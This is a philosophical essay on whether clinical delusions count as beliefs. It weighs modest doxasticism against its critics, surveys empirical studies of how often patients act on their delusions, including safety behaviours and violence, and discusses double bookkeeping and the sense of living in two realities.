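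This reply would also exclude some ordinary prejudices from being beliefs. Suppose that a landlord turns away a tenant because he thinks that people of her race don't pay the rent, although several of his most reliable tenants have been of that race. If his prejudice is too irrational to be a belief, some other state must explain what he did, and that state would have to combine with his wish for rent just as a belief would. Noordhof argues that people use the word "belief" for the most general kind of state about the world on which they act, so a philosopher who wants to restrict it should give a reason. There may be one, and the choice between a broad and a narrow concept of belief depends partly on what the concept is for. But few people would deny that the landlord has a belief just to avoid saying that LU had one.

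### The positive case for belief

A doxasticist has to show that delusions play enough of the roles of beliefs to count as beliefs. Smithies and colleagues list four ways Capgras and Cotard delusions resemble beliefs. Patients assert them with apparent sincerity, sometimes cite evidence for them, sometimes act or react as if they were true, and sometimes draw conclusions from them.

Sincere assertion is some evidence of belief, but people can be wrong about their own minds. Patients also draw conclusions from their delusions. Young and colleagues described in 1992 a patient with Cotard delusion in South Africa who reasoned that since it was hot and he was dead, he must be in hell. Noordhof mentions a man who thought his wife was a former colleague he disliked. He was willing to go home from hospital with her, which seems to show that he didn't really believe it. But he became angry and brandished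 his walking stick when she tried to kiss him, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have liked another woman to kiss him. He had combined the delusion with what he knew about his wife and reached a sensible conclusion.

Yet a child who pretends that the floor is lava also draws sensible conclusions, so inference alone cannot show that a patient believes something. The child's pretence stops affecting what she does sooner than a belief would. When someone calls her to dinner, she walks across the floor. Noordhof builds this difference into his account of belief. He proposes that, of the states that can combine with a desire to produce action, belief is the one that does so in the widest range of contexts. This need not be every context, since a person may be distracted or forget.

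Bortolotti relies on a similar contrast in her reply to Dominic Murphy, who argued that the dispute ends in a stand-off because imagining can explain a patient's behaviour as well as belief can. Someone watching a film about aliens may feel real fear and flinch at the screen, but the fear ends soon after the film does. People with persecutory delusions move house again and again to escape their enemies, leave their jobs, or stop seeing their families in order to protect them. It is very hard to explain years of such costly behaviour without supposing that they believe the danger is real. (Bayne and Pacherie had earlier defended doxasticism against Gregory Currie's version of the imagination view.)

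Bortolotti's other main argument is that we have to take delusions literally to understand the people who have them. Her later chapter discusses a man who said he had a full-scale nuclear reactor inside him, and a woman who said she was always pregnant and giving birth to a series of Messiahs. An interpreter who accepts the rationality constraint will look for something more reasonable that they might mean. Perhaps the man feels that something is wrong with his body, and the woman would be willing to bear Messiahs if God asked her to. But the man was worried about the reactor and frustrated that others did not believe in it, and the woman felt privileged. Bortolotti argues that these reactions make sense only if they believed what they said.

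This is a good reply to someone who thinks the man was speaking metaphorically, although people can also feel frustrated when others ignore a metaphor for their pain. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks the woman imagined giving birth to Messiahs and mistook her imagining for a belief, since she would probably have felt privileged in that case too. A patient's actions over months or years are better evidence, because few imaginings guide action for so long.

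The positive case is therefore strong for persecutory and other elaborated delusions, but weaker for circumscribed ones, such as when a Capgras patient does not look for his missing wife. Bortolotti thinks that delusions generally affect behaviour, and she explains many of the exceptions by problems that often accompany delusions, such as depression and loss of motivation. Such problems would be excusing conditions in Noordhof's sense, but they show only that the man *might* have the belief despite his inaction. One still needs positive evidence that he does, and in the most circumscribed cases there may be little beyond what he says.

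### What modest doxasticism claims and concedes

Bortolotti calls her position modest doxasticism because it makes modest claims about both belief and delusion. Radden, in a 2010 review of *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, summarises the book's minimal conditions for attributing a belief. The state must have some inferential relations with the person's other attitudes, show some sensitivity to evidence, and be capable of affecting behaviour. A dog's belief that there is a squirrel in the oak tree meets these conditions, and according to Bortolotti, so does the suspicion of a patient who thinks the nurses are poisoning her but eats their food.

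For people, she adds that the person should endorse the content of the state. People usually show this by reporting the belief with conviction, offering reasons for it and acting on it in relevant circumstances. The reasons need not be good. A woman who believes that a president is secretly in love with her may tell doubtful friends that he once noticed her at a demonstration. This is poor evidence, but by giving it as a reason she treats the claim as her own view of how things are.

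The requirement of endorsement leads Bortolotti to make several concessions. Some patients with schizophrenia report that other people's thoughts occur in their minds. Suppose a woman says that the thought that her neighbours are thieves is in her mind but is somebody else's. If she does not endorse the thought, she does not believe it, though she may still believe that somebody put it there. Bortolotti also concedes that delusional moods are not beliefs, and that delusions which a patient endorses only poorly are borderline cases. People with advanced dementia may have lost so many memories that they cannot fit a delusion into any account of their lives. Bortolotti allows that it may be useful to describe some of these people as in between believing and not believing. She claims only that most delusions, the typical ones, are beliefs.

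She also allows that scientists may one day find nothing in the mind that corresponds exactly to the everyday notion of belief. She compares belief to Cinderella. Perhaps no girl ever lost her shoe at a ball and married the prince, but some girls do suffer abuse in their families and later find happiness. Likewise, some real psychological state may resemble belief closely enough to explain what people now explain by talking about beliefs.

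Bortolotti also offers no theory of how delusions arise. Jakob Hohwy and Vivek Rajan proposed that delusions are more like perceptual illusions than beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after one has measured them. Bortolotti says she will "settle for a tie" against this proposal, since a state may arise from faulty perception and still function as a belief. But she denies that delusions are as fixed as the illusion, which persists however much one argues with oneself. She quotes Chapman, whose 2002 first-person account of delusions describes a four-step system for questioning, recognising, arguing against and replacing them.

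After so many concessions, one may wonder how much of Bortolotti's account is left. Barrett and Wright complain that she never defines delusion, so it is unclear how she could know that most delusions are beliefs. They also notice that she treats some delusions as exceptions because the patient does not own the thought, not because it is too irrational. That seems consistent with her position, since she thinks irrationality was never the test for belief. But it does mean that her account now depends mostly on endorsement and very little on her continuum from rational to irrational.

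Radden worries instead that Bortolotti developed her ideas about ownership mainly by discussing thought insertion, one of the most bizarre symptoms. Patients with delusional jealousy or paranoid systems assert their delusions with full authority and often defend them with impressive logic. Radden is right that Bortolotti's analysis explains little about what has gone wrong in these patients. But on the narrower question of whether they have beliefs, Radden's observation supports Bortolotti, because these patients clearly endorse what they say.

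The most serious objection to modest doxasticism concerns its minimal conditions. Bortolotti denies that any interesting notion of rationality is the mark of belief, but Smithies and colleagues reply that her own conditions presuppose one. A man might become convinced that it is Tuesday whenever he sees a cat, and lose the conviction whenever he sees a dog. What he sees changes his state, but nobody would call this sensitivity to evidence. To exclude him, Bortolotti must say that evidence should move a belief in roughly the right direction at least some of the time, which is already a minimal standard of rationality.

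The objection seems correct, but it does little damage to doxasticism. Bortolotti would have to give up the claim that belief requires no rationality at all, and say instead that it requires less than her opponents suppose. Her view would then be close to that of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that believers need only a "modicum of rationality". This would leave unclear how much rationality is enough, which is Noordhof's complaint about lowering the standard. The lack of guidance matters most for the circumscribed delusions.

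### Whether a difference in degree could become a difference in kind

If belief requires a minimal amount of rationality, there is some point on Bortolotti's line beyond which a state is no longer a belief. The absence of gaps in the line does not show that delusions fall short of this point. A person who loses one hair at a time will eventually be bald, although no single hair makes the difference. Bortolotti herself seems to accept something like this about endorsement when she says that a radically compromised capacity to endorse a claim undermines the grounds for attributing the belief. So a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind, and the doxasticist has to show that delusions have not reached that point.

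Smithies and colleagues argue that delusions are not too irrational to be beliefs. They say that if the standard for belief is low enough for ordinary irrational beliefs to meet, delusions arguably meet it too, because their irrationality is continuous with that of ordinary beliefs. But continuity alone cannot support this conclusion, since the minimal standard might lie between the ordinary beliefs and the delusions. They also cite the fact that delusions function in many ways like beliefs, which supports the conclusion better.

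There are two main ways to argue that delusions are not beliefs. One is Murphy's argument that clinicians diagnose a delusion when our everyday understanding of other people fails. We can understand why a mother refuses to believe that her son is a thief, or why someone who grew up in a distant culture believes things that seem strange to outsiders. Murphy thinks delusions are puzzling in a way that these beliefs are not. Bortolotti answers that this is false of the common delusions of jealousy and persecution, whose content is often mundane. Even a very bizarre delusion can lead to behaviour that makes sense, as when someone who believes she is dead stops eating. Murphy is probably right that it is hard to understand how anyone could come to believe such a thing, but a delusion with a mysterious origin is still a belief if it functions as one.

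The other argument starts from the fact that delusions can violate several norms at once. Most of Bortolotti's examples illustrate one norm at a time. Superstitions are poorly integrated with other beliefs, prejudices resist evidence, and hypocrites fail to act on what they say they believe. These examples don't show that a state could have all three faults, each to a high degree, and still be a belief. For example, a man might say with apparent sincerity that he is an excellent driver, though he has caused three accidents. He agrees that excellent drivers hardly ever cause accidents, but sees no connection with his own case, and he insists that his wife drive whenever the children are in the car. Any one of these facts alone would leave it fairly clear that he believed what he said, but together they make it doubtful. If so, it is not a double standard to have the same doubt about a patient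 whose delusion combines the same three faults.

Most delusions are probably not like this, though that is an empirical question. Patients with persecutory delusions draw inferences from them and often change their lives because of them, and in treatment trials their conviction tends to fall. Such delusions may violate the norm about evidence very badly, but they meet the other two well enough. The argument therefore applies mainly to circumscribed delusions that the patient neither reasons from nor acts on. It is hard to be more exact because nobody has a way to measure irrationality across the three norms. Barrett and Wright object that Bortolotti calls delusions highly irrational without saying how much irrationality counts as high. The same objection applies equally to an opponent who says that delusions are *too* irrational to be beliefs.

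Smithies and colleagues would prefer to set no minimum standard of rationality for belief. They ask the reader to imagine communities of "madmen", a figure borrowed from Lewis, whose beliefs are not even minimally rational. Because irrationality comes in degrees, they think a line that admits every actual irrational belief but excludes these imaginary ones would be ad hoc. On their view, people understand "belief" partly through their own experience of feeling convinced, so a person could have beliefs that follow no norm of reasoning. If they are right, no degree of irrationality could stop a delusion from being a belief, and even the man who ignores his wife's disappearance may believe that she is gone.

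However, a line can be vague without being arbitrary. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but someone of two metres is tall and someone of one and a half metres is not. A feeling of conviction is also probably not enough for belief. Noordhof remarks that someone who feels convinced that the bridge under her is about to collapse should at least become anxious and walk faster. If she strolls on and admires the view, it is unclear in what sense she is convinced.

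## How often patients act on their delusions

The argument from action guidance relies on the claim that delusions do not lead patients to act. Psychiatrists used to think this was roughly true. In his 1924 textbook, Eugen Bleuler wrote that deluded patients "really do nothing to attain their goal", and most later textbooks either agreed or ignored the matter. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, found hardly any data to support this opinion. More than half of the patients they studied had acted on a delusion within a single month.

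### What patients and their relatives reported

The researchers checked hospital admissions in south London over seven months and found 98 patients with at least one delusion that was not simply an expression of their mood. Fifteen refused to be interviewed or were too confused in their thinking, which left 83. Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most to them, and an interviewer asked how it had affected their behaviour over the past month. The questions covered things the patient had done because of the delusion, such as writing to someone, hitting someone or trying to move house, and things they had stopped doing, such as seeing friends or taking the bus. The researchers counted both as acting on the delusion.

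On this measure, 60% of the patients had acted at least once and 20% at least three times. (In the paper's abstract, the first figure is "half".) Most commonly, patients had stopped meeting their friends, which 36% reported. Almost as many had tried to stop whatever they thought was happening, 25% had tried to protect themselves, and 18% had hit someone.

Wessely and colleagues also interviewed relatives, social workers and others who knew 59 of the patients, asking them only what the patient had done. A panel of three psychiatrists and a psychologist then judged whether the behaviour fitted the patient's delusions. By this method, 48% had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion, and 77% on at least one delusion.

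These rates are similar, but the two methods often disagreed about which patients had acted. Buchanan (1996), in *The phenomenological correlates of acting on delusions*, a thesis on the same sample, compared the two reports using a stricter definition of self-reported action. The panel found action in 47% of the patients who had described themselves as acting and in 52% of those who had not, so the two reports agreed about as often as expected by chance. One woman of 22 thought people were trying to harm her by occult means, and said she had done nothing about it. Her parents reported that she had assaulted them, climbed out of a window to escape them, and gone to the police about their diabolic powers. A woman of 30 who believed her neighbours were impostors said she had asked them who they really were and had looked for somewhere else to live, but her sister had noticed neither.

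Both methods can miss actions based on delusions. Patients can report such an action only if they realise that the delusion was their reason, and they must be willing to say so. Relatives see only part of what a patient does and may not understand it. One man wore a green tie because he believed that the IRA was watching him and that the tie would protect him, but anyone who didn't know this would have had no reason to connect the tie with a delusion. The panel could count only behaviour that it could make sense of. One patient's main delusion was that thoughts entered his mind from spaces in the air. He had behaved oddly, but nobody could say what behaviour would follow from such a belief, so the panel classed him as not acting on it.

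Buchanan trusts the patients' own accounts more, because informants often knew little and the panel had to guess at motives. Wessely and colleagues think that each method measures something different, and that the true rate may be higher than they reported. The disagreement makes it risky to say whether any particular patient in the study acted on his delusions, but acting on them was common by either method.

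### Which delusions patients act on

The panel's ratings suggested that patients were more likely to act on a main delusion if it was persecutory. *Dimensional Approach to Delusions* (Appelbaum et al., 1999) supports this. This American study included 1,136 psychiatric inpatients at three sites, 328 of whom had definite or possible delusions. Appelbaum and colleagues used a modified version of the London interview to ask about the two months before admission. They scored each delusion separately for action and inaction, meaning things the patient refrained from doing because of it, and so did not report what percentage of patients acted. Persecutory delusions scored high on both and caused more distress than other delusions. Grandiose delusions scored low on action, although patients held them with particular conviction.

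One might expect patients to act more often the surer they are that the delusion is true. Buchanan, Reed and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on Delusions. II*, looked for the features of a delusion that go with acting on it in 79 of the London patients. Conviction was not among them. Acting went instead with having evidence for the delusion, having looked for such evidence, becoming less sure when challenged, and feeling sad, frightened or anxious because of the delusion. Appelbaum and colleagues likewise found no relationship between conviction and either action or inaction. (The London study is sometimes cited for the opposite result. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, lists high conviction among the features it linked with acting.)

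Buchanan's thesis counts as "actors" only the 23 patients who reported a pattern of aggressive or defensive acts. Of these, 57% had looked for evidence that would confirm or refute the delusion, compared with 16% of the other patients, and 83% found the delusion frightening, compared with 46%. When interviewers presented each patient with a hypothetical fact that contradicted the delusion, about half of the actors became less convinced, compared with one in seven of the others.

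Buchanan tested 24 features, so a few would probably have shown an association by chance. The link with looking for evidence holds after correcting for this, but the link with fear does not. Almost all the associations disappeared when Buchanan used the informants' reports to decide who had acted. The patients also described their feelings in an interview up to a month after the events, and fleeing from neighbours may make someone more frightened of them.

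The finding about conviction may not be a problem for doxasticists, even though people are usually readier to act on what they are surer of. The patients did not differ much in how sure they were. Over 80% were absolutely or almost certain, and it is unclear why those two groups should behave differently. What people do also depends on what they want. A man who is only fairly sure that his neighbours plan to kill him may have more reason to act than a man who is certain that God has chosen him and is happy to wait for instructions.

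Anti-doxasticists who combine the arguments from evidence and action need patients whose delusions neither respond to evidence nor guide action. In Buchanan's study, 45 of the 79 patients ignored the hypothetical contradiction and were not counted as actors. However, Buchanan's definition of an actor leaves out avoidance and most single acts. If 60% of the original 83 patients reported at least one act or avoidance, then some 27 of the 60 whom Buchanan did not count as actors must have done so. The number whose delusions meet both conditions is therefore probably much smaller than 45, though it is unlikely to be zero.

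### Safety behaviours

Patients with persecutory delusions mostly take precautions, as other frightened people do. These safety behaviours can be as simple as staying indoors or being especially friendly to a suspected enemy. Freeman's group found that all 25 patients in a 2001 study had used them, and that 96 of 100 patients in a 2007 study had done so in the previous month. Patients who were more distressed used them more.

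In the study of 100 patients, safety behaviours were not associated with negative symptoms, the psychiatric term for the loss of motivation and social withdrawal that schizophrenia often brings. Avoiding people is a common safety behaviour, and from the outside it can look just like this withdrawal. The lack of an association suggests that these patients were not simply apathetic.

Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, recruited 64 people in Hamburg with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder and at least elevated persecutory ideas. In the previous month, 59 of them (92.2%) had used a safety behaviour. Most had taken precautions, such as making themselves less visible, while in a situation that frightened them. Avoidance was the most frequent kind of safety behaviour overall, and confronting a supposed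 persecutor was among the least common.

The questionnaire has a separate category for "delusional" safety behaviours, which do not logically reduce the threat. Its example is thinking about going to one place while going to another, to mislead persecutors who may be able to read one's mind. But this would be a sensible precaution if the persecutors could read minds. It therefore meets the definition of action guidance, which is based on what would make sense if the delusion's content were true, just as locking the door does.

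Schönig and colleagues then followed the same people through a week of ordinary life. A smartphone prompted them ten times a day to report their persecutory ideas, their feelings and what they had done to protect themselves (their safety behaviours). When someone had stronger persecutory ideas than was usual for them, they tended to report more safety behaviours at the next prompt, about 80 minutes later on average. More safety behaviours also predicted stronger persecutory ideas at the following prompt. Both effects were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.16 and 0.13 respectively.

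The Hamburg study is better evidence of action guidance than a count of patients who acted, because a state guides action only if it helps to produce the behaviour. In the surveys, the link between delusion and behaviour depends on patients' accounts of their reasons or a panel's judgement of what is plausible. In Hamburg, the ideas came before the precautions, though something else, such as a bad day, could have caused both. Participants also missed a third of the prompts, and the entry requirement was low enough that some of them may have had suspicions rather than delusions.

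### Why the rates differ

Two more recent studies, both by researchers in India, used the London interview with people who had schizophrenia. Patel (2019), in *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia*, reports that 51 of 77 patients had acted on their delusions. Verma (2023), in *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia*, reports 34 of 56. The main results so far range from 28% to 92%:

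| Study | Patients | What counted | Source of the report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wessely and colleagues | 83 | Any act or avoidance because of the main delusion | Patient | 60% |
| Wessely and colleagues | 59 | Behaviour that fitted the main delusion | Informant and panel | 48% |
| Wessely and colleagues | 59 | Behaviour that fitted any delusion | Informant and panel | 77% |
| Buchanan | 83 | A pattern of aggressive or defensive acts | Patient | 28% |
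| Patel | 77 | Acting on a delusion, as assessed with the London interview | Patient and informant | 66% |
| Verma | 56 | Acting on a delusion, as assessed with the London interview | Mainly patient | 61% |
| Schönig and colleagues | 64 | Any safety behaviour | Patient | 92% |

Much of this variation comes from how studies define acting. The 60% and 28% figures come from the same 83 patients answering the same questions. Patel's list of actions includes losing one's temper (25.9%), which another researcher might call an emotion. The rate also depends on how many of a patient's delusions a study considers. Most patients have several, and the London rate rose from 48% to 77% when the panel considered all of them.

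Counting avoidance as action raises the proportion of Verma's patients who acted on their delusions from 61% (34 of 56) to between 63% and 68% (35 to 38 of 56). Verma classed the other 22 patients as not acting, but one of them said that the delusion had stopped them from meeting friends, one from watching television, one from going to work, and one from doing other things they would normally have done. These answers could have come from anywhere between one and four patients, so the exact total is unknown.

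According to informants, 8 of the 22 also felt unsafe at home and took extra precautions, such as putting a chain on the door. Counting them as well brings the total to between 42 (75%), if the patients who avoided things are among the 8, and 46 (82%), if none of them are. These percentages are only an illustration, because Verma's paper has some inconsistencies, including two different figures for the number of men. Still, changing only what counts as acting on a delusion lowers the proportion who did nothing from 39% to around 20%.

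For the philosophical question, avoidance should count as acting on a delusion. A woman who stays indoors because she thinks assassins are waiting outside is doing what would make sense if they were. But it is hard to know why she stays indoors, since she might also be depressed, tired or short of money. Counting all avoidance will therefore include some people whose delusion had nothing to do with it, but leaving it out altogether will miss the most natural way to act on a fear.

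The choice of patients also affects the rates. Most of these studies recruited people in hospital, and people often go into hospital because of something they have done. Someone who has a delusion but doesn't act on it may never see a psychiatrist, so hospital rates are probably too high as an estimate for everyone with a delusion. The Hamburg researchers also recruited outside hospitals and found an even higher rate, but only among people with persecutory ideas.

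The stage of the illness may also matter. Buchanan quotes the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis, who wrote in 1941 that patients often fail to act on fleeting or chronic delusions, but usually do act on delusions early in an illness. It was the first admission for 35% of the London patients. Many of Bleuler's patients had lived for years in an asylum, where they also had fewer opportunities to act. Bleuler may have been right about them, even though he was wrong about people with delusions in general.

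### Violence and other drastic acts

Some patients seriously harm themselves by acting on their delusions. David Ames reported in 1984 on a man who believed he had a second head belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, and when that failed he tried to shoot it off and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. It is hard to see why anyone would do this unless he took the head to be real. Imagining a second head might frighten a person, but it would not normally give him a reason to shoot at it.

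Some patients with Cotard delusion stop eating, which in some cases could kill them. This also makes sense given the delusion, since the dead do not need food. But it is less clear evidence than the case of the second head, because Cotard delusion often accompanies severe depression, which can take away a person's appetite on its own. To tell which was responsible, one would want to know whether the patient refuses food because she believes she is dead, and whether she has also given up other things that only the living need.

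Cases like these show that delusions can guide action, but not how often they do, because doctors are more likely to write up a man who shoots at his second head than one who only complains about it. Buchanan points out that the literature on acting on delusions consisted largely of such reports. It includes the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who killed the Prime Minister's private secretary in 1843, apparently mistaking him for the Prime Minister, because he believed the Tories were persecuting him. A reader who relied on this literature would think delusions lead mainly to violence.

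Serious violence is uncommon. Of the 59 London patients with informants, 17 had shown minor violence and 2 had shown serious violence in the month before admission. According to *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia*, about 10% of people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders are violent at some point in their lives. This is a higher rate than in the general population, though estimates of the increase range from none to sevenfold and are higher for women. Mohiyeddini attributes much of the excess to alcohol and drug misuse.

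Researchers also disagree about how much of the violence is due to delusions. *Risk factors for violent crime in patients with schizophrenia*, a Chinese study, compared 308 violent offenders with schizophrenia to 139 non-violent patients and found that the odds of being in the violent group were 2.57 times as high for those with persecutory delusions. But McLaughlin's 2021 review, *Do reality distortions contribute to an increased risk of violent offending*, found the evidence contradictory, with several population surveys showing little or no contribution from delusions and hallucinations. The American researchers who had interviewed the 1,136 inpatients followed them for a year after discharge and found that those with delusions were no more likely to be violent in the following ten weeks than those without.

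None of this supports anti-doxasticism. Low rates of violence would be evidence against belief only if we would expect a person who believed the delusion to be violent, and usually we wouldn't. A person who really had dangerous enemies would be wise to keep away from them, and most of the Hamburg patients tried to do this. In the London study, informants' reports of patients acting on delusions were unrelated to their reports of violence.

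### From rates to individual patients

On these figures, delusions in general guide action. Roughly half to three quarters of hospital patients act on a delusion within a month or two, depending on how one counts, and nearly all patients with persecutory delusions take some precaution. Delusions may still guide action less reliably than beliefs do, as an anti-doxasticist could reply, but these studies cannot show this because none of them measured how often people act on their ordinary beliefs. People don't always act on those either. For example, many people believe that they should see a dentist but do nothing about it in most months.

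A rate also describes a group of patients, whereas the question about belief concerns each patient's state. Suppose that 60% of patients act on their delusion in a given month. Every patient might have a belief that leads to action in six months out of ten. Alternatively, 60% of patients might have a belief that leads to action every month, while the rest have some other state that never does. Doxasticism could be true of all the patients in the first case and only 60% in the second, but a one-month survey would give the same result for both.

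A survey covering two months could help to tell them apart. If each patient has a 60% chance of acting in any month, and one month does not affect the next, 36% will act in both months, 48% in only one and 16% in neither. In the mixed group, 60% will act in both and 40% in neither. The American researchers repeated their questions at five follow-up interviews, so they may have the data to make this comparison, though their 1999 paper reports only on the period before admission. Both possibilities are probably too simple, since patients differ in their delusions and circumstances.

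Even a patient who never acted on a delusion might still believe it, but be in what Noordhof calls excusing conditions. The man whose delusion was that thoughts reached him from spaces in the air had no obvious way to act on it, and hospital staff may supervise other patients too closely for them to act on theirs. A man who would search for his missing wife if he could leave the ward is in a different state from one who could leave but doesn't search.

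## Double bookkeeping and the sense of two realities

Some patients not only fail to act on a delusion but also do things that would make little sense if it were true. Bleuler described asylum patients who called themselves pope and emperor but helped to manure the fields, and a self-proclaimed queen of heaven who ironed the other patients' shirts. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, describe one of their own patients, who claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him. He left his open ward, apparently undisturbed, and bought an ice cream at a kiosk.

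The man with the ice cream is harder to explain than the pope. A real pope confined to an asylum might well help on the farm, because the staff told him to or because he was bored. But a man who thinks killers are waiting outside has an obvious reason to stay indoors, and nothing suggests anyone made this man leave.

### From Bleuler's term to theories of two realities

Double bookkeeping is Bleuler's term for the way some patients live with a delusional reality and the shared one side by side. He introduced it in his 1911 book on schizophrenia, in a section on the mental functions that the illness leaves intact. Some of his patients seemed so absorbed in their psychosis that it was nearly impossible to interact with them, yet they knew very well what was going on around them. The delusional reality could also outlast the obvious illness. One professor appeared to have given up his delusions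 but dedicated his latest scientific treatise to the mistress who had figured in them. Bleuler did not define the term clearly or explain how anyone could live this way.

The psychologist Louis Sass revived the idea of double bookkeeping in the 1990s. In *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, Porcher explains it with an example from Philip Gerrans. Suppose a violent headache makes someone think he has a brain tumour. If he enters this thought in the book he uses for everyday life, he will soon cross it out, because he remembers taking a blow to the head at boxing practice. In the second book, he isn't committed to replacing a thought with a better-supported one, so the thought that he has a tumour stays.

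Sass's main example is Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who published an account of his illness in 1903. Schreber was convinced that he had to redeem the world by turning into a woman and giving birth to a new race. The superintendent of his asylum wrote in a legal brief that Schreber took his delusions for unassailable truth and for an adequate motive for action. Schreber agreed that he was certain of them but emphatically denied that he would act on them. He said they concerned only God and the beyond and could never influence his behaviour in worldly matters. However, he was writing in a legal dispute and may have wanted to seem harmless. His delusion evidently did affect his behaviour, at least in private, since he also reported standing before a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing what looked like a woman's breasts.

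In 2009 the philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed a more general theory, drawing on William James and the sociologist Alfred Schütz. On this view, everyone lives mainly in a shared everyday reality but spends time in others, such as those of plays, novels, games and dreams. A person with a delusion has entered another reality, which may be hard to leave. Gallagher compares some delusions to a theatre where the lights fail to come on at the end. A man might regard his wife as an impostor in the delusional reality but happily eat her cooking in the everyday one. Anyone who treats his delusion as a false belief about everyday life will therefore, in Gallagher's phrase, "target the wrong world".

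Gallagher's patient moves back and forth between realities, but according to Parnas and colleagues, a patient with schizophrenia lives in both at once. The delusional one seems to the patient truer and more profound than the other. They describe a man of 22 who felt overwhelming happiness one evening at an amusement park and, on the way home, suddenly thought that he might be a saviour. The idea came as a revelation rather than through reasoning, with the kind of certainty people have about being in pain, and evidence about the public world could not undermine it. Parnas and colleagues trace such revelations to a disturbance of the self. People normally experience their thoughts and feelings as their own, but in schizophrenia some of these seem to come from something alien, and the patient takes this for contact with another reality.

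The two theories make different predictions about what the man at the kiosk would have said if asked, while he was paying, whether anyone was out to kill him. He should have denied it if he had switched to everyday reality, but he might have calmly confirmed it if he was living in both realities. Parnas and colleagues do not report what he would have said.

Philosophers often use Bleuler's term more loosely. Bortolotti (2010), in *Double bookkeeping in delusions*, applies it to patients who endorse attitudes that conflict with their delusions, give bad reasons or none for the delusions, or fail to act on them. A patient could do all of this without a sense of living in two realities, so researchers have to ask patients whether they have that sense.

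### Interviews with 25 patients

Parnas's group in Copenhagen did so in a 2023 study. They interviewed 25 patients, 24 with schizophrenia and one with schizotypal disorder, a related condition. Eight were in hospital and the rest outpatients. Each interview lasted one to four hours and was mostly conversational, but the interviewer had to cover four topics: whether the patient experienced a double reality, how it had begun and developed, what kind of truth the psychotic experiences had, and whether the patient felt ill. The researchers identified a fifth topic, the difficulty of putting these experiences into words, when they analysed the transcripts.

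All but one of the patients described living in two realities, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining patient did. For 18 of them, the second reality was another dimension or a deeper layer of the world. One of these patients lived both in the world of everybody else, "where we know that the table is a table", and in a private world of visions and voices, and found it easy to keep the two apart. The other six described a world inside their own heads and claimed no special insight from it. One of them compared it to a film that sometimes kept running during dinner with the family.

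Since childhood or early adolescence, most patients had sensed two realities and felt fundamentally different from other people. The sense of two realities usually persisted between episodes of psychosis. When patients were most at ease, they could keep the realities separate and did not usually act on the psychotic one in the shared world, but in acute episodes the two collided.

Most patients could also distinguish their psychotic experiences from ordinary ones, and knew that other people did not share them. This did not make them doubt the experiences, which some called more real than reality. When asked how he knew, one patient who used to think he was Jesus or had been chosen for something great said he just knew, as one knows that gravity exists. Another said that her daydream world had an emotional reality but did not have "a quality like the table". A third saw that it made no sense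 to think her frontal lobes were made of starlight, but still felt deep inside that they were.

The researchers conclude that none of the patients saw schizophrenia as an illness like a physical one. Patients were more willing to call anxiety, depression or lack of energy an illness, and they tended to see the psychosis as part of who they were. All but one found something good in it, most often creativity. But the patients' views seem more varied than the researchers conclude. One man said that now that he felt better, he knew that his idea of being Jesus was a delusion and part of his illness.

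The study is too small to show how common double bookkeeping is, and 24 out of 25 is probably too high for schizophrenia in general. The researchers had already published their theory when they did the interviews, and their interview guide required them to ask about double reality. They also excluded patients who were acutely ill, had a forensic status or had undergone coercive treatment. These patients are the most likely to have acted drastically on a delusion, so the finding that patients keep their two realities apart may partly result from their exclusion.

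The researchers also think that double bookkeeping is specific to schizophrenia and related disorders, but they had no comparison group. Many people without schizophrenia have absorbing daydreams or believe in a spiritual realm, and some of them might have given similar answers. Patients may also have learned to speak of "my own world" after psychiatrists told them for years that nobody else could hear the voices. Still, the study is good evidence that some patients have a sense of two realities, because the descriptions are detailed and varied, and the interviewers are unlikely to have suggested starlight or the running film.

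### Porcher's argument from action and argument from experience

Porcher draws two arguments against doxasticism from double bookkeeping. The first is the argument from action guidance, on which these patients' delusions lack the functional role of belief. Porcher thinks that it is inconclusive, because many patients do act on their delusions and those who don't may have some other reason for not acting. He finds the argument from experience more forceful:

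1. There is something it is like to believe a claim.
2. Double bookkeeping is not like that.
3. Therefore, patients who keep double books do not believe their delusions.

Porcher bases the second premise on how patients talk. They hedge, shift their descriptions and use similes. The mathematician John Nash said that his delusions were "kind of like a dream". The man who said that he had two families told his interviewer that he felt he was making the story up as he told it. Another patient had always had some doubt about their fears of microwaves and a brand of baked goods, but had acted for long periods as if the fears were unquestionably true. This case is roughly the reverse of Bleuler's pope, because the behaviour fits the delusion but the conviction is missing.

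Porcher doubts that any category of everyday psychology, including belief and imagination, fits these states. Such categories help people deal with one another, but they leave out the cognitive and neural processes that an explanation of delusions would need. He would rather ask what causes the patient's experiences and why the patient interprets them in this way. He allows that talk of belief may still be useful in therapy or in court.

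The first premise of the argument is doubtful. People believe that Paris is in France even while they are asleep or thinking about something else, and believing it need not feel like anything. When a belief comes to mind, it may come with confidence, unease or no particular feeling. The strangeness that patients report may also belong to their experiences and not to their attitude towards them. Someone who sees what looks like a ghost has had an extraordinary experience, but may then believe in ghosts in an ordinary way. One of the Copenhagen patients had seen and heard things for 17 years, and attributed them to an "astral dimension" because no other explanation made sense. This seems to be a belief that the patient reached by reasoning.

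A sense of two realities does not clearly favour anti-doxasticism either. If the man at the kiosk thought that the killers had surrounded the hospital in another reality, he could believe this and still buy his ice cream, since they could not shoot him in this one. On this reading, double bookkeeping changes the content of his belief, but he still has a belief. Gallagher would resist this, because he thinks that a delusion is primarily something a patient lives through, not a collection of odd beliefs about another world. The man also seems to have been talking about the actual hospital. But many of the 18 patients who spoke of another dimension apparently did have beliefs about it.

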